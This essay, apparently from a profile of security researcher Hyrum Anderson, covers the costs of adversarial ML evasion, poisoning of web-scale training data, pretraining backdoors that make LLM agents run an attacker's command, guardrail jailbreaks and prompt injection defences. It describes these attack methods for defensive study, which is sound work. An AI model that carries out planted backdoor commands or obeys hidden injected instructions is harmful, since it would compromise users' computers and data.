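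In the 2021 phishing track, contestants had to get ten web pages past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Four teams achieved all 70 evasions in the 42 days allowed, and the organisers ranked them by fewest queries. The winners, two scientists from the security firm Kaspersky, used 320 queries but were the last of the four to finish, on the final day. The third-placed contestant, working alone, used 608 but was the first to submit and finished on day 12. The fourth-placed team used 9,982, apparently through automation.

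If everyone worked every day until they finished, the winners spent 84 person-days (2 × 42) and the third-placed contestant spent 12. That is a ratio of seven, though the researchers say eight. The table lists their attacks and the fourth team's at 10 cents a query. All the prices and the fourth team's three days of work are invented.

| Team | Queries | Person-days | Total at $500 a day | Total at $5 a day |
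|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 320 | 84 | $42,032 | $452 |
| Third | 608 | 12 | $6,061 | $121 |
| Fourth | 9,982 | 3 | $2,498 | $1,013 |

If a day's work costs $500, the winning attack costs about seven times as much as the third-placed one, and the attack with the most queries is the cheapest. The figure of 84 days surely overstates the winners' work, since they first submitted on day 31 and said they had waited to see how others did. But the conclusion hardly depends on that figure, because the 288 queries they saved were worth only $28.80, less than half an hour of one person's pay.

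However, on Facebook, a spammer who made a burst of queries could lose his account. If each query carried enough risk of that, the winners' restraint in making queries would be worthwhile. The right measure therefore depends on the system under attack.

Few researchers have attempted such a calculation. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed the 1,549 papers that four leading security conferences published from 2019 to 2021 and found 88 on attacks against machine learning or defences against them. Only three gave a cost in dollars, for items such as a projector or a cloud provider's fees, and none priced the attacker's labour. Seventy-eight of the 88 dealt only with deep neural networks. Security products often use other methods, including decision trees like EMBER's, which have no gradients for an attacker to follow.

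Apruzzese and colleagues propose that a defender first judge how likely an attack is by comparing what the attacker would earn with what the attack would cost. The defender then combines that likelihood with the possible damage to estimate the risk. A defence is worth building only if its cost is acceptable for that risk.

### Objections to the title

The researchers concede that they have not proved their title. They end by remarking that "perhaps real attackers do compute gradients", and call for better forensic methods to find out. The handful of results from the incident database does not show that attacks are rare, because Siva Kumar and colleagues had found that most security engineers could not detect an attack on a model. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), a survey of practitioners, found cases of evasion and poisoning, but these are not evidence that anyone used gradients.

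In May 2026, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* repeated the claim that there was no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to get past a network intrusion detector. Its source was earlier work by Apruzzese, so it does not independently confirm the claim.

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) showed that gradients can help in attacking a detector in commercial use, so such attacks are not limited to laboratory models. The attack uses the gradient to find the positions in a file that matter most, then tries different changes there and keeps the best. The paper does not show that criminals use this method, and the researchers acknowledge that an attacker might choose changes at random instead.

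Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security firm Sophos, raised a harder objection in 2022. He argued that calculating an attack takes less work than building a tool whose output varies enough to leave no recognisable pattern. He expected Sophos to block most published attacks within hours if anyone used them on a large scale, which would force the attacker to rewrite the tool. Gym-malware's output, for example, could be recognised by its odd section names.

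In 2022 rewriting a tool meant paying an expert. Language models can now do much of this work, and attackers can run capable ones, such as DeepSeek v4 Flash, on their own computers. The table's last column shows what could happen if AI cut the price of a day's expert work to $5. The fourth team's attack would go from cheapest to most expensive, because queries would make up nearly all of its cost. Limits on queries would then influence attackers' choices more than they do today. Cheap labour would make guessing cheaper too, so criminals might not turn to gradients. But the economic argument does not rule this out permanently, and a company that relies on the argument needs to recheck the prices as AI improves.

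Edward Raff and colleagues nonetheless argue that most applications do not need a robust model, meaning one hardened against manipulated inputs. A strong point in their favour is that hardening can make a model less accurate. If it raised the false positive rate of the malware detector in the earlier example from 0.1% to 0.2%, a company scanning a million harmless files would get 1,000 extra false alarms, whether or not anyone ever attacked the model. For a system that few people want to fool, or whose mistakes are easy to reverse, limiting access and checking important decisions would usually be a better use of the money. The argument is much weaker for malware detectors and phishing filters, which criminals try to get past every day and would attack with gradients as soon as that became the easiest way.

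## Protecting training data and language models

Researchers who study poisoning usually assume that an attacker can already change some of the training data, and study how much damage he could do. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied whether an attacker could change the data at all, and how much it would cost him. Anderson was one of the nine authors, as was Will Pearce, who had built Counterfit. The group concluded that someone with little skill or money could change the data, because the people who build and use large datasets rely on two assumptions that often fail.

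### Two misplaced assumptions about web data

One assumption is that a web address still holds what the dataset's maker saw there. Billions of images are expensive to store, and sharing copies raises copyright and privacy problems. The maker therefore publishes a list of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures from the original sites. If the owner of a domain name stops paying for it, someone else can take it over and put a different picture at the old address. Everyone who downloads the dataset after that gets the new picture with the old caption.

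All ten datasets that Carlini and colleagues examined had this weakness. For $1,000, an attacker could have bought domains holding between 0.02% and 0.79% of the images, depending on the dataset. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of either of two collections of captioned images, about 40,000 images in LAION-400M or 75,000 in COYO-700M. COYO-700M was vulnerable on the day it came out because its makers had taken nearly a year to collect it, and some of the domains had already lapsed.

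An attacker needs even less than these small shares. The researchers trained an image model on a private copy of LAION-400M in which they had replaced 1,000 pictures, or about one in 400,000. The model mislabeled a chosen picture the way they wanted 60% of the time. In a second test, they got an image generator's safety filter to flag a chosen picture as unsafe more than 90% of the time. They also bought some of the lapsed domains, returned only error messages, and counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

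The other assumption is that editors remove bad edits before anyone copies the page. Wikipedia asks developers not to crawl its live site. Instead, it publishes a snapshot of all its articles twice a month, and many training datasets use these snapshots. Volunteers undo about half of all vandalism within five minutes, but the average time is 2.5 hours. Since the snapshots followed a predictable schedule, an attacker could edit a page shortly before Wikipedia copied it. Editors might soon correct the live article, but the snapshot would keep the bad version.

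Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get bad edits into 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles this way. The median for the other languages they studied was 8.2%. They made no edits themselves, and they expected the site's bans and limits on rapid editing to keep a real attacker well below these figures.

They also looked for signs that anyone had already swapped pictures in two of the image datasets. The only suspicious domain they found belonged to a speculator showing advertisements. Web-scale poisoning was a clear risk without a known threat, in the terms Anderson used in 2021.

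### Checking downloads and delaying snapshots

The defence for image datasets is a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents. Any change to the file produces a different code. The dataset's maker publishes a hash for each image, and the user's software discards any download whose hash does not match.

The hash check stops swapped pictures, but it also rejects harmless changes, because a website that shrinks or recompresses a picture alters its hash. Carlini and colleagues tried the check on Conceptual Captions, a Google dataset from 2018. Of its 3.3 million pictures, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals. The check would therefore have rejected 1.8 million available pictures, although the researchers had found no attack in the dataset. A looser kind of hash tolerates small changes, but attackers can design pictures to fool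 it.

Six of the ten datasets nonetheless published hashes after the researchers contacted their maintainers. The researchers also added an option to the most popular download tool that checks the hashes, which help only people who use that option or something like it. Two older datasets of faces had included hashes before the study, but most of the scripts people used to download them didn't check the hashes. Three large datasets released after the paper first appeared had no hashes.

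The researchers suggested that Wikipedia copy articles in random order over a whole day. This would protect about 90% of them, because an attacker wouldn't know when each one would be copied. Alternatively, Wikipedia could hold each snapshot for a day and apply corrections from trusted editors before releasing it. Editors would then catch about 90% of vandalism instead of 50%.

Neither remedy works for Common Crawl, an archive of web pages that supplies most of the text in many language models' training data. It has no trusted originals to compare pages with and no editors to correct them.

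### How much poisoned text a language model needs

A language model first learns from a huge body of general text (pretraining), then from smaller sets of chosen examples that teach it to follow instructions. Researchers used to measure poisoned data as a percentage of the pretraining text. By that measure, larger models looked safer because they train on more text, so an attacker would have to plant more documents.

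Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that an attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their percentage of the training text. They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough for the attack to work and 100 were too few, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

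However, the poison in these experiments only taught the models to produce gibberish after a particular phrase. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to plant a more dangerous backdoor, one that makes an agent run an attacker's command on the user's computer. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text and kept all later training clean. In the most effective version, a model with 4 billion parameters issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 93% of the test prompts, compared with 13% for a model with 0.6 billion parameters. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests of ability.

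In this experiment, 0.1% of the text came to about 500,000 documents. Hu and colleagues also tried a weaker version of the attack with 2,500 documents, but they trained only one model that way, and it issued the command on only 1.4% of prompts. The widely quoted figure of 250 documents is therefore not a reliable estimate of how many are needed to make an agent do serious harm. The true number could still be far below 500,000, because Hu and colleagues did not try the strongest version of the attack with fewer documents.

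It is also uncertain how much planted text would reach a model. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, simulated an attacker who posts in the public comment sections of websites. They found comment sections on 3.4% of crawled pages. The planted text survived conversion to plain text 71.9% of the time, and 5.5% of what remained passed the usual quality filters. At these rates, planted text would survive from about 0.13% of all crawled pages (0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055). For comparison, Wikipedia supplies 0.067% of the documents in one large modern dataset. The 0.13% estimate is probably too high, because it assumes the attacker can post on every page with comments, while real websites block bots and delete spam.

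The two 2026 papers disagree about whether larger models are more vulnerable. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one company over its rival. After clean instruction training, their smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while a model ten times larger kept less than 15%. Hu and colleagues found that the backdoor worked better in larger models. A plausible explanation is that instruction training contains much that can shift a general preference but almost nothing that would disturb a response to a rare trigger. All these models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones, so neither trend necessarily holds for those.

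Hu and colleagues recommend checking where training data comes from, but they admit that a filter would have to catch nearly every poisoned document. They consider it more practical to control what an agent does by running it in an isolated environment, giving it few permissions and asking a person to confirm risky commands. Anderson's advice to rely on ordinary access control supports the same approach.

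### From Robust Intelligence to Cisco's AI Defense

Robust Intelligence, the start-up Anderson joined in 2022, sold software that ran what the company described as hundreds of automated tests on a customer's model and its data before release. Once the model was in use, an "AI firewall" checked all its inputs and outputs, according to CX Today's *Cisco to Acquire Robust Intelligence, the AI-Focused Security Startup*. In Harvard Magazine's *Understanding AI Vulnerabilities*, co-founder Yaron Singer said of the tests and the guardrails that "we pioneered both".

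The company also gave away the AI Risk Database, which it created in March 2023 to help people judge models they found on public websites. At launch, the database held test results and risk scores for more than 170,000 models, according to the company's press release in SalesTechStar, *Robust Intelligence Releases the AI Risk Database to Evaluate Supply Chain Risk*. That August, MITRE (2023) announced an open-source version, which it had helped improve and planned to eventually host with its ATLAS tools. Researchers at Indiana University were adding a way to look for known flaws in the software used to create a model.

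Cisco, already an investor in Robust Intelligence, announced in August 2024 that it was buying the company. SiliconANGLE's *Cisco snaps up AI model and data security startup Robust Intelligence* (2024) reported that the price was undisclosed. The purchase closed in October, and Cisco now describes the start-up as being "at the core" of both Foundation AI, the group behind Foundation-Sec-8B, and AI Defense. Cisco introduced AI Defense, a security product, in 2025, according to Narcisi (2026) in *Cisco Puts Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Behind AI Defense Red Teaming*.

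AI Defense offers a version of everything Robust Intelligence did. *Cisco AI Defense to Add Anthropic’s Claude Mythos for AI Red Teaming* (Chang and Varakantam, 2026) describes two kinds of testing. Standard tests look for common problems such as prompt injection and leaks of sensitive data. In adaptive tests, the customer describes its concerns in plain language, and an automated tester devises attacks for those concerns and adjusts them based on the system's answers. In November 2026 Cisco announced that it was adding Claude Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model, to the adaptive tests. Cisco says that customers can test only systems they have permission to test, and that it can trace each test to a named person.

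AI Defense's guardrails have replaced the firewall, and customers can adjust them to guard against weaknesses that the tests uncover. The database's nearest successor is a scanning service that, according to Cisco's *AI Supply Chain Risk Management*, checks public models for malicious code, licence problems and doubtful origins before a company adopts them. It is unclear whether anyone still updates the open-source database.

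All of this is Cisco's account of its own product. To judge a guardrail, a buyer would need to know what share of attacks it stops and how many harmless requests it blocks, and neither figure can be worked out from the number of tests, however large.

### Vetting models from public websites

Since joining Cisco, Anderson has written mostly about the AI supply chain, meaning the software, models and data that a company takes from others. In *Your Endpoint Is Secure Against AI Supply Chain Attacks*, a February 2025 post for Cisco, he and the product manager Jesse Munos say that companies worry about prompt injection but instinctively react first to supply chain risks. Security teams often block Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, which prevents their developers from using free models that competitors are using. Anderson and Munos want companies to allow downloads and check them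 automatically.

New models appear too quickly for people to check them by hand. In an August 2025 post for Cisco, Anderson and Alie Fordyce report that Hugging Face gained a new model every seven seconds on average, or about 12,000 a day. They announced that Cisco would scan every public file on the site. Cisco had also updated its free antivirus program, ClamAV, to look for malicious code in model files. Some common model file formats can carry commands that run when the file is opened, so opening a file can infect a computer even if the user never queries the model.

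Scanning addresses only part of the problem Anderson and Munos describe. They also list poisoned training data and backdoors in a model's weights (the numbers it learned during training) as risks. A malware scanner looks for harmful code, but a model can learn a backdoor from poisoned text without having any harmful code in its file. The poisoned agents that Hu and colleagues trained would presumably pass such a scan, as they passed the tests of ability. A company that installs a scanned model still has to limit what the model can do.

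### Guardrails, prompt injection and agents

Safeguards on finished models also have a mixed record. In 2023, Anderson and colleagues at Robust Intelligence and Yale University reported in a paper known as TAP that automated testing got past the safeguards of leading models on most test requests. Researchers at Robust Intelligence also reported getting past separate guardrails released by Nvidia and Meta.

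A large part of the difficulty is that attackers can keep trying. If a guardrail stops 99% of attacks and each attempt is independent, the probability that at least one of 100 attempts gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. It helps to limit repeated attempts and to ensure that a single success achieves little.

The models in the TAP paper are long out of date, so its results are weak evidence of how often an attack would succeed in late 2026. There is little later evidence on how well guardrails work in real use. *Agentic AI and Security* (2025) includes an expert's opinion, not a measurement, that "we have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks", meaning prompt injection. The article recommends splitting an agent's work so that no single step combines private data, text from strangers and a way to send information out. An email assistant that reads messages from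 strangers would then be unable to forward the user's private mail in the same step, even if a hidden instruction directed it to.

Anderson took a similar view in *How do you Navigate AI Security in an Evolving Landscape* (2023), an interview published by the venture capital firm Unusual Ventures. "We're co-evolving the systems we build with their security", he said, and predicted that hackers would find holes in AI fairly easily over the following year. He advised companies to accept that AI carries risk and then control that risk with several layers of security.

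His later advice on prompt injection is narrower. In the March 2025 post for Cisco about AI 100-2, he and Fordyce recommend further training and real-time detection against instructions that an attacker types directly. Against hidden instructions, they suggest further training with human feedback, input filtering, and either a second language model as a moderator or tools that examine a model's internal workings. Cisco sells detection and filtering. The post leaves out AI 100-2's advice to restrict what a model's output can affect, which still works after a filter has failed.

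That layer matters most for agents, because an agent that follows a hidden instruction can delete files or send messages, while a chatbot can only give a bad answer. None of Anderson's three signed Cisco posts from 2025 discusses agents, although AI 100-2 does.

### Security and AI safety

In the *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, Chang, Saade and colleagues (December 2025) define AI security as protecting systems from unauthorised use, disruption and tampering, and keeping people accountable for what the systems do. They define AI safety as helping to ensure that systems behave ethically, reliably, fairly and in line with human values. They want companies to handle the two together because attackers attack both at once, for example by using one prompt injection to get past a content filter and steal data.

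Their catalogue lists 19 attacker goals, 40 techniques and 112 variations on them, along with 25 categories of harmful content and other safety problems. AI Defense's standard test reports refer to it. In the report, Cisco also compares the framework with four alternatives, including ATLAS and AI 100-2, on seven points such as supply chains and content safety. Cisco rated its own framework as fully covering all seven, and none of the others as fully covering more than one.

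Anderson is not among the framework's five authors, so it is evidence of Cisco's view but not of his. His own posts treat harmful behaviour mainly as something for a company to control. For instance, he and Munos count both malware and models whose behaviour breaks company policy as supply-chain risks.

The three posts do not discuss catastrophic risk or people losing control of AI. Two of them announce products and the third summarises a taxonomy, so the omission is weak evidence of what he thinks. He came closer to the subject in 2021, when he said that human attackers worried him far more than an AI hacking on its own. But agents could not do much hacking then, and he may have changed his mind.
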